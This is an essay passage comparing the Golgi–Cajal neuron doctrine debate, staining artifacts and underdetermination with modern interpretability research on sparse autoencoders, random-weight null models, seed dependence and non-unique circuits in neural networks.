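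Nansen is also hard to count as a founder of the neuron doctrine. Golgi pointed out that Nansen placed nervous activity more in the network of fibrils than in the cells. Evidently, someone could deny that cells fuse and still doubt that the single cell was the unit of function.

The law of one-way conduction has a similar history. Thomson points out that the American psychologist William James had proposed that nervous pathways always run from sensory cells to motor cells, and that Sherrington did not cite him.

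### What a skeptic can say

The case that anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine too soon has to be pieced together from several writers, most of whom had other purposes. Part of it concerns who wrote the history. Jones says that the picture of Golgi and Cajal as contemporaries at war comes from Cajal's autobiography and later writings. Golgi had largely finished his work on the organization of the brain by 1883, five years before Cajal published anything on the subject. Bock adds that fourteen American neuroanatomists founded a Cajal Club in 1947 with the stated aim of revering him, and that articles for the centenary of the Nobel Prize concentrated on Cajal and almost completely ignored Nansen.

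Cajal's autobiography may also be wrong on small points. He wrote that he first saw the black reaction in 1887, but his collection contains a slide stained with it that he dated 1886 by hand.

All this is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius developed the doctrine, but it is weak evidence that the doctrine lacked support. The forerunners Bock names worked on different tissues, and several of them did not use the black reaction. If they deserve more credit, the doctrine had more independent evidence behind it in 1891 than Cajal's account suggests.

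The skeptic has a better argument about the gap between nerve cells. Distillations says that Cajal could never observe this gap and took the absence of color in his preparations to represent it. An area without color shows only where the stain stops, yet Cajal wrote to Golgi in 1889 that his slides were so clear that "all doubts concerning certain facts are absurd". Waldeyer, who made the doctrine famous, had not studied the connections between neurons. According to Bock, Cajal later complained that Waldeyer had only written a popular review of Cajal's work in a German weekly and invented a word.

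More embarrassingly, the neuron doctrine's defenders dismissed evidence as an artifact when it was largely correct. In the late 1890s Held and another anatomist, Leopold Auerbach, published pictures of motor cells in the spinal cord with nerve endings packed densely over their surface. Reduced silver showed far fewer, scattered endings. J. Z. Young, who had discovered the fused giant axons of the squid, was among those who dismissed the crowded pictures. In 1956 he and Ralph Wyckoff looked at the same kind of cell with an electron microscope and found it densely covered with endings.

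George Gray later worked out why the silver had misled people. The silver colors a ring of fine filaments that only some nerve endings contain, so the other endings stay invisible. The ring also lies some way back from the membrane, so under a light microscope the gap between the ending and the next cell looks much wider than it is.

The reduced silver slides Cajal presented as confirmation were weaker evidence against fusion than he believed. They still showed where the fibers went, and the crowded endings Held drew do not show that cells fuse. But anatomists had rejected Held's correct observation of those endings largely because it came with the mistaken theory that cells fuse.

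### What the cell theory could settle

Bock finds it puzzling that anyone believed in a network once biologists had established that animals and plants consist of cells. If the neuron doctrine were only the cell theory applied to the brain, the success of the cell theory everywhere else would have been a strong reason to accept it in advance.

But the cell theory already allowed for fused tissue. *The discovery of the growth cone* traces the idea of a continuous nerve network partly to work on muscle, whose fibers biologists had recognized as single units with many nuclei. An anatomist could therefore propose that nerve tissue was built the same way without rejecting Schwann's cell theory.

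In *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, Guillery goes further and argues that the doctrine claims more than the cell theory does, and that in many cases the extra claims no longer hold. The doctrine's claims about which way a signal runs, and about a whole cell acting as one unit when it signals, are not part of the cell theory, so even strong evidence that the brain consists of cells could not support them. *From the cell theory to the neuron theory* also treats the two as separate theories. Both prevailed, but it describes the cell theory as having permanently transformed biology, and the neuron theory as a necessary simplification that did not predict where neuroscience would go.

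### Two kinds of underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines the choice between theories when it fits more than one of them. Philosophers disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, but only together with assumptions about the instruments and everything else involved. When a prediction fails, the scientist cannot tell by logic alone whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the assumptions. Duhem thought this was more of a problem in physics than in physiology, but the black reaction is a good example of it. An observer could conclude from a slide that an axon ended where the stain stopped only if the silver had reached the tip, the knife had not cut the fiber, and the lens would have shown anything beyond. Golgi could keep his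 theory of a nerve network by denying any one of these assumptions.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, replied in 1990 that anyone can save a theory by blaming something else for the evidence against it, but that this does not make the theory as reasonable as its rivals. Golgi could always blame the silver stain, but he had no good reason to after methylene blue showed the same endings.

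A year later Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added that two theories can make the same predictions at one time and different ones later, because new instruments change what counts as observable. In an example of this temporary underdetermination, "the membranes touch" and "a bridge 50 nanometers wide joins the cells" predicted the same view through a light microscope in 1906 but different electron micrographs by 1956.

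Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could distinguish the theories. A real example is hard to find in this dispute. A network with valves between its cells comes closest, but it differs from a set of separate cells mostly in name. Better instruments later settled the question that divided Golgi and Cajal.

Temporary underdetermination may still be serious. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of, and someone later thought of another that fitted the old evidence just as well. The gap junction is a fair example. In 1906 anatomists chose between fusion and contact, and nobody had proposed two complete membranes with tiny channels running through both. Cajal's remark about an unknown system of filaments shows that he knew a future stain might surprise him, and scientists can do little more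 than that about ideas nobody has had yet.

### Grading the evidence by date

The strength of the evidence for the doctrine depends on the claim and the year. The table has two rows for the claim that neurons touch without fusing, because evidence against fusions wide enough to see is not evidence against thinner ones. The grades are judgments, and a reader could reasonably set some of them a step higher or lower.

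| Claim | 1891 | 1906 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron grows from one embryonic cell | Fair | Good | Strong |
| Each nerve fiber belongs to one cell | Good | Strong | Strong |
| Cells do not usually fuse where a light microscope could show it | Fair | Good | Strong |
| Cells do not join by bridges too thin for a light microscope | Very weak | Weak | Fair |
| Signals cross from cell to cell in one direction | Weak | Good | Strong |

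In 1891 the claim that each nerve fibre grows from a single cell rested on His's studies of embryos and the growth cones that Cajal had begun to describe the year before, and the chain theory was still a serious rival. By 1906 work on cut nerves had badly weakened the chain theory. Golgi called that evidence "of only indirect value", reasonably, because regrowth in an injured animal need not copy development in an embryo. Harrison's cultures of living tissue removed most of the remaining doubt.

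The claim that each nerve fiber belongs to a single cell was the best-supported part of the doctrine from the start. Everyone agreed that it was true of motor fibers, and by 1891 Kölliker's list of sensory fibers and Forel's experiments also supported it.

In 1891, the evidence for the neuron doctrine came mostly from one stain, Golgi's, applied to a few regions of the nervous system, often in very young animals. By 1906, methylene blue had confirmed some of the free endings, including some in adults. By 1934, anatomists had spent another generation looking for fusions between nerve cells in vertebrates without finding a kind that others could reliably see.

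The skeptic is right that the evidence before electron microscopy could not rule out bridges between neurons that were too thin to see. In 1891, the only relevant evidence came from degeneration, and it was weak. By 1906, Sherrington's work on reflexes had made some boundary between neurons likely. Loewi's experiment on hearts later gave less reason to assume bridges, but did not rule them out. None of this evidence deserves a rating above "fair".

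Cajal's 1891 law that nerve signals travel one way extended findings from the eye and the nose to the whole nervous system, and two examples were weak support for such a general claim. By 1906, experiments on spinal roots and reflexes supported one-way conduction between cells but not within them. Thomson notes that in Stockholm neither Golgi nor Cajal mentioned Sherrington's evidence of backward conduction, though it would have helped Golgi.

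On these grades, Kölliker's caution suited the evidence of 1891 better than Waldeyer's confidence did. Foster and Sherrington were just as careful in their 1897 textbook, writing that "so far as our present knowledge goes" the tip of an axon branch only touches the next cell. Accepting the doctrine with that qualification was justified. In 1906 Cajal called his account of the neuron's form definitive, which the evidence did not yet justify, although almost all of it turned out to be true.

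### Was Golgi irrational?

Popular accounts criticize Golgi harshly. Distillations describes a man of "rigid nature" who kept believing in his nerve network against all the evidence and became "a prisoner to this idea". Cajal thought Golgi's views could be excused in 1886 but not twenty years later, and complained that Golgi's Nobel lecture had ignored nearly everything published since. Bock agrees Golgi had not kept up.

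Cajal's complaint is false as stated, because Golgi's lecture discusses Bethe, Apáthy, Nissl, Holmgren and Cajal's own reduced silver method. But Golgi was selective. He spent pages on the inside of the nerve cell, where specialists disagreed, and said nothing about methylene blue or the climbing fibers.

Several of his objections were sound when he made them:

- Cells that start out separate might fuse later.
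- A result from worms need not hold for vertebrates.
- Dynamic polarization was one interpretation among several that fitted the anatomy.
- Different stains gave conflicting pictures of the fibrils, so nobody should use them yet for or against the neuron.

The last of these was especially fair-minded, because some of the pictures favored his side.

Electron microscopists later showed that Golgi's comparison with skin cells, which had seemed sound in 1906, was mistaken. The fibrils stop at a thickened patch on each cell's own membrane instead of passing into the next cell. The patches on neighbouring cells face each other across a gap too narrow for a light microscope to resolve, so his best example of hidden continuity was another case of contact.

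*Domingo Sánchez y Sánchez (1860–1947)* suggests that network theories succeeded because nobody yet knew that nerve cells release transmitters. This may be true of some anatomists, but it does not explain Golgi's view, since he said that signals could pass between fibers without fusion. It also does not explain why most anatomists accepted separate cells long before Loewi's experiment.

Golgi had no good explanation for why degeneration stops between cells, why signals in reflexes travel only one way, or why many axons end around the bodies and dendrites of particular cells.

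An article in *Brain Structure and Function* calls Golgi's and Cajal's views "highly complementary". That is defensible if Golgi's view is taken to be that groups of cells act together and influence one another by more than one route. It cannot be right about the two men's anatomical claims, which contradicted each other.

In 1906 Golgi had good grounds for saying that nobody had proved the neuron doctrine, but no comparable grounds for saying that his network was an anatomical fact. He asked Waldeyer's followers to rule out connections they could not see, yet never required himself to demonstrate the connections he believed in. This double standard is a common one and was not irrational. Cajal also applied a double standard when he demanded that any fusion look as sharp as a free ending.

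## Artifacts in tools that read neural networks

Neither Golgi nor Cajal could try the black reaction on a brain known to have no nerve network, to see whether the slides would show one anyway. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can run a very similar test by applying the tool they use on trained networks to one that has learned nothing. A case that lacks the structure the tool is supposed to find is called a null model. Several popular tools show plenty of structure in null models.

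### What there is to read in a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it, partly according to the tokens that came before. The list for a token at a given layer is an activation vector, and these vectors are the model's internal activity. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each vector has 2,304 numbers.

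Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that control each layer's arithmetic, until its predictions improve. A researcher can print out every weight and activation, so nothing is invisible in the way an unstained nerve cell is. But nobody chose these numbers by hand, and they come without an explanation. Interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for, such as whether the activations at some layer record that a sentence is about law, and whether the model uses that information.

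The single numbers in a vector make poor units, because one of them often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more things than it has numbers by giving each thing its own direction, a pattern across the whole vector, and using only a few directions at a time. An activation vector x would then be a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

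where the f's are directions and most of the a's are zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of this kind. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the settings below for Gemma-2-2B.

1. The researchers run 500 million tokens of text through the language model and collect the activation vectors from one layer.
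2. An encoder turns each vector into 73,728 strengths, 32 for every number in the vector: z = f(Wx + b). The function f sets most of the strengths to zero.
3. A decoder holds one direction d for each strength and adds them up to rebuild the vector: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make a loss as small as possible.

The standard loss is

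loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the active strengths, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, 2,304 suitable directions could rebuild any vector perfectly, and none of them would need to represent anything. Some versions have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. In the main comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, about 160 of the 73,728 strengths (0.2 percent) were active at a time.

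Researchers call each direction, together with its strengths, a feature, and hope that it represents something. The loss does not measure whether it does. If the superposition hypothesis is right, rebuilding the vectors from the directions the model uses may give the lowest loss, but other sets of directions could also give a low loss.

73,728 features are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models label them. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features. For each, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages in which the feature was most active, and it wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify which ones did. The feature's score was the share it got right, and guessing would give about 0.5.

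A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't follow that the language model learned the feature or uses it.

### Early warnings and a dead salmon

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They found that the maps could still look plausible after they randomized the network's weights. Around the same time, others found that probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activity, could do well on randomized embeddings. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described illusions in which single neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to represent concepts.

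*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects these cases and many later ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

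### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave sparse autoencoders the same kind of test. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first step of training;
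- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of each original set of weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They trained autoencoders on each version and labeled 100 features from each autoencoder. In their main scoring test, a language model was given passages with some tokens marked and used a feature's label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models. An earlier study had also found that labeling scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. So the problem seems to get worse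 as models grow, at least within this range.

One feature from a fully randomized network was active on the token "Stark", as in Tony Stark, Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The labeling model described it as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Anyone reading only the label might conclude that the network had a concept of authority.

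The token "Stark" was in the text, and the random network's activity did change when it appeared, so the feature was really there and isn't quite an artifact like a silver crust on a slide. The method added only the grand label. A user would make a separate mistake by assuming that a feature with a good score must come from training.

### Why a random network looks organized

A defender of autoencoders can reply that a random network keeps the structure of its input. This is easy to show for a layer that only multiplies. Suppose each input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few entries of z are not zero. A random layer multiplies x by some matrix W, which gives

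Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few components are active. An autoencoder can search for them in the output much as it could in the input. Real layers also include steps other than multiplication. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with such a step, and in some tests the output looked sparser than the input. Even input with no structure came out fairly sparse. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, and the experiments don't show which effect matters more.

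The control supports the defender, because the labeling scores fell to chance once words no longer had stable vectors. The procedure therefore does not produce good scores from noise. A study of chess-playing models also found that autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a rare word already corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, need not appear as anything rare in the input.

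Heap and colleagues also tried a measure that does separate the networks. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most and worked out what share p of the activity fell on each token. The entropy of these shares,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it mostly stayed low, as it would for features like "Stark". High entropy alone is no sign of meaning, because the control had it too. But only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels.

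This addresses much of the concern about single features, but only if researchers report entropy along with the scores. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. First they built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check which directions an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance in the vectors. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for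 each vector, recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers built three restricted autoencoders for comparison. The first had decoder directions frozen at random values. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (within about 37 degrees). The third had random, frozen encoder weights, so training could set only the threshold at which each feature became active and the direction it added.

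These are the results for one common type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the experimenters change features to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, while it still outputs that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. On labeling, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one kept near its random starting values scored 0.88.

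Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In their statistical tests, across three layers in two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

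An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target and 1 for leaving everything else alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that baseline. At layer 19 of the same model, every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained ones, so that comparison provides very little evidence about random parts.

The second baseline is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a random starting direction is usually almost perpendicular to a particular feature. If it can move 37 degrees, it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random starting direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The directions therefore can't match the features closely, but they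 can still move a long way toward them. When the experimenters tightened the limit on movement to a cosine of 0.95, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

The frozen encoder is the most worrying case, because each of its features responds to a randomly chosen direction in the language model's activity. Roughly 30 percent of these features still got labeling scores above 0.7. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a nameable topic by chance. They may still reflect something real, since they describe activity in a trained language model, but the autoencoder did not have to discover it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

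### Measuring the gain over a random network

A low score for a random network and a high one for a trained network would be reassuring, but how big does the gap need to be? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a standard statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to many randomized copies, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

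With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this to probes in three experiments:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. At no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on randomized BERTs, although the later layers were moving ahead.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies.
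- **Geography.** A probe on Pythia's embeddings, before any layer had acted on them, already explained about 45 percent of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the end. The trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers they were clearly ahead of the random ones.

BERT still has information about sentiment and grammar, but much of it is in the words themselves and survives random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing doesn't separate this information from what the trained layers add, but comparing it with a probe on a randomized copy does. In the geography experiment, the copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured only what the layers added. If the embeddings had been random too, it would have measured everything the model learned.

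A null model can't catch every mistake. In a small example from the same paper, a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and turns its output on if either is on. Someone who disables B finds that A is enough, and someone who disables A finds the same of B. They could publish different mechanisms, and both would pass a comparison with a random network, because the real network does perform the task. They would have to set A and B separately to find out that both are connected to the output.

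### Are there better scores?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six standard measures in SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Two of the measures, which test whether removing features affects only the intended concept, did badly. With some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. On artificial data, one ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

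The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. When Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, the score varied by only about 0.2 percent. It separated very different autoencoders well but did not reliably distinguish similar ones. Korznikov and colleagues used five concept types, so their small probing gaps might change on the larger set.

Chanin could not check labeling scores against a known answer, because artificial directions have no meaning for a label to describe. By repeating the labeling, Chanin found that two scores from single runs should differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is taken seriously. The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is only slightly larger than that, although Chanin measured a different autoencoder.

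A stricter test compares the effects of removing similar features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of a vision network, each from a different random start, and paired their most similar features. Li then removed a feature, removed its partner separately, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder, 12 to 70 percent of pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, like one of those Korznikov and colleagues used.

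Trained autoencoders can pass a test that random ones fail, but this control is easy to beat because geometry almost guarantees that a random decoder will fail, whatever the trained one has learned. At the layer where Li removes the features, the squared error between two partners is at least 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their directions. The vectors in these networks have 768 numbers, so even the best of 6,144 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. That puts the error at 0.98 or more, far above the pass mark of 0.25.

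The pairs that passed are better evidence. Two autoencoders that started from different random numbers produced features with nearly the same effect, which is hard to explain as luck. But they shared their training images and method, so they could also share an error, much as Cajal's stains shared the limits of the light microscope. Li used only a trained vision network. Features like "Stark" come from stable patterns in the input, and autoencoders trained on a network with random weights might match just as well on those features.

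## Do interpretability tools favor the picture their users expect?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a sum of directions, so every feature it returns is a direction. Most people who use autoencoders expect to find directions, and they would find them even if the network stored its information in some other way.

The expectation comes from a broader view of how networks work. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions behind much of the research: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect them into circuits, and the same features and circuits recur in different models. Like the neuron doctrine, this view combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

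### Neurons, directions and circles

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe three rival pictures of how a network stores information:

- in single artificial neurons, each of which is one number in the activation vector;
- along directions, or in flat subspaces that several directions span;
- in curved or otherwise nonlinear arrangements that no set of directions separates cleanly.

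Early researchers examined artificial neurons one at a time, an approach that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects with the neuron doctrine. It had some success, as when Andrej Karpathy found single neurons with a recognizable meaning in a language model in 2015. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers turned to studying directions in activation space.

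The best evidence for directions comes from changing them. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction, or feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. A direction with no connection to the bridge would be very unlikely to have that effect. The experiment shows that this direction influences the model, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model works the same way.

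The best-known evidence against a purely directional picture comes from Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle lies in a plane, so the days still occupy a flat subspace, but no single direction represents "day of the week". The same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues described a case that is harder to fit into the directional picture. In what they called onion features, the length of a vector carries information as well as its direction.

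*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to recover a curved shape like this circle. A tool can find a small group of directions that together span the circle's plane, or it can place landmark points around the circle. The directions could reconstruct each day's point perfectly without revealing that the days form a ring. Landmarks would trace the ring, but someone reading their labels one by one would see only seven separate days. Whether a tool has recovered the concept therefore depends on which kind of answer the researcher asked for.

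### The assumption inside each autoencoder

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into different autoencoders. In a standard autoencoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the vector's numbers exceeds a threshold. The feature is therefore active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

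They tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, where each concept was a cluster of points. Some clusters lay far from the center, where a straight line could separate them from the rest. Others lay closer in, where any line that separated off the whole cluster also included parts of others. They measured success by the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. The two standard types of autoencoder, ReLU and JumpReLU, scored 1 on an outer cluster and never more than 0.5 on an inner one. A feature would score 0.5, for example, if it were active for all of its own concept and for all of two others just as common.

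TopK autoencoders have a different weakness, because they keep a fixed number of the largest feature strengths however complex the concept is. Hindupur and colleagues tested them on five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The autoencoder explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when the fixed number was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a setting that suited the simplest cluster was much too low for the most complex one.

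Hindupur and colleagues also built their own autoencoder, SpaDE, whose features respond to how close a vector is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both the outer and the inner cluster. That isn't very surprising, since distance separates the clusters and SpaDE is built on the assumption that distance separates concepts. Its results on an image model are more informative, because nobody arranged that model's activity to suit SpaDE. Its best features there matched a few classes perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim SpaDE is the best choice in general, and they warn that its features can become too narrow.

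Hoche noticed much the same thing about stains in 1899. An anatomist who chose one had gone some way toward choosing a theory.

### One network, many lists of features

Even autoencoders of the same type can give different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, differed. They used a matching algorithm to pair each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

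Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In a larger autoencoder, trained on the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

This is still far more than chance would give, so the autoencoders found something stable, either in the network or in the text it processes.

With nine seeds instead of two, about 35 percent of the features in one autoencoder still had no match in any other. If each new run had the same independent 58 percent chance of missing any given feature, only about 1 percent would remain unmatched after eight more runs (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore recur much more easily than others, and the ones that rarely recur depend heavily on the starting weights.

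Some of the unmatched features have good labels, which suggests that they are not just noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trained only the first autoencoder could easily have concluded that this feature was a basic unit of the model, while someone who trained only the second might never have found it.

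The dependence on seed also varies with the tool. Older ReLU autoencoders agreed with one another across seeds more than TopK autoencoders did. Longer training increased agreement, while adding features reduced it. A tool with a strong bias can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement alone is not a reason to prefer ReLU autoencoders.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its size as well as its random seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). They tested completeness by moving features between autoencoders of different sizes, mostly trained on the small language model GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768. Adding features like these to the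 smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

Making the autoencoder larger creates a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes, each along its own direction. Six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger autoencoder can instead learn nine features, one for every combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, together they add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" feature represents the same point with a strength of √2, so it adds only about 1.41. The combined feature therefore gives a lower loss, even though the network may never treat blue squares as a unit.

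Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In a test with five options, GPT-4o-mini matched a list of parts to the right feature 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.

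The decomposition is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but it doesn't identify the atomic units. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions and, like the first, was designed to represent its inputs as sparse sums.

### More data, more agreement

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a result that seems more favorable to the idea of a fixed set of features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text and compared each one with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2 percent of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29 percent did. On an optimistic reading, more data brings every autoencoder closer to the features that the network really has.

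Ghosh and colleagues used good controls to measure the effect of data. They kept the model, layer, number of features and sparsity setting the same, and changed how much activity the autoencoder received. They also compared sampling that activity at random with picking vectors that were as different as possible from one another. Random sampling usually gave better reconstructions, but picking varied vectors gave better labeling scores in 79 percent of comparisons. Someone who wanted easily named features could therefore get more of them just by changing the sample.

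But a rising match with a reference shows only agreement with that reference, which could contain errors. It would help to know how well two autoencoders agree when each is trained on 500 million tokens with a different seed. If their agreement is close to Paulo and Belrose's 30 or 42 percent, the 29 percent is most of what more data could achieve. Sharing a seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google's public collection of autoencoders all used one seed, and they suspect this partly explains an earlier study's success in matching features between layers. Repeating the experiment on a network with random weights would also show how much of the increase comes from patterns in the text.

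Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on smaller and larger datasets will converge on the same features under four conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions contain the same features. If there were a single correct list of features, convergence would follow, but partial convergence doesn't show that such a list exists.

Other work makes the disagreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds less alarming. Lan and colleagues found that features from different autoencoders span similar spaces, even when the autoencoders come from different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the signal and gather in small subspaces that recur. This would happen if part of the activity filled a subspace evenly, with no preferred axes. Two autoencoders could then use different axes to describe the same activity equally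 well, much as two maps can use different grids for the same town. On this reading, the subspace is real, but the individual features within it are partly a product of the method.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Interpretability researchers also try to explain how features or neurons work together. They look for a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces some behavior, and then for the algorithm the circuit carries out.

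Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

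They first ran every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 parts computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

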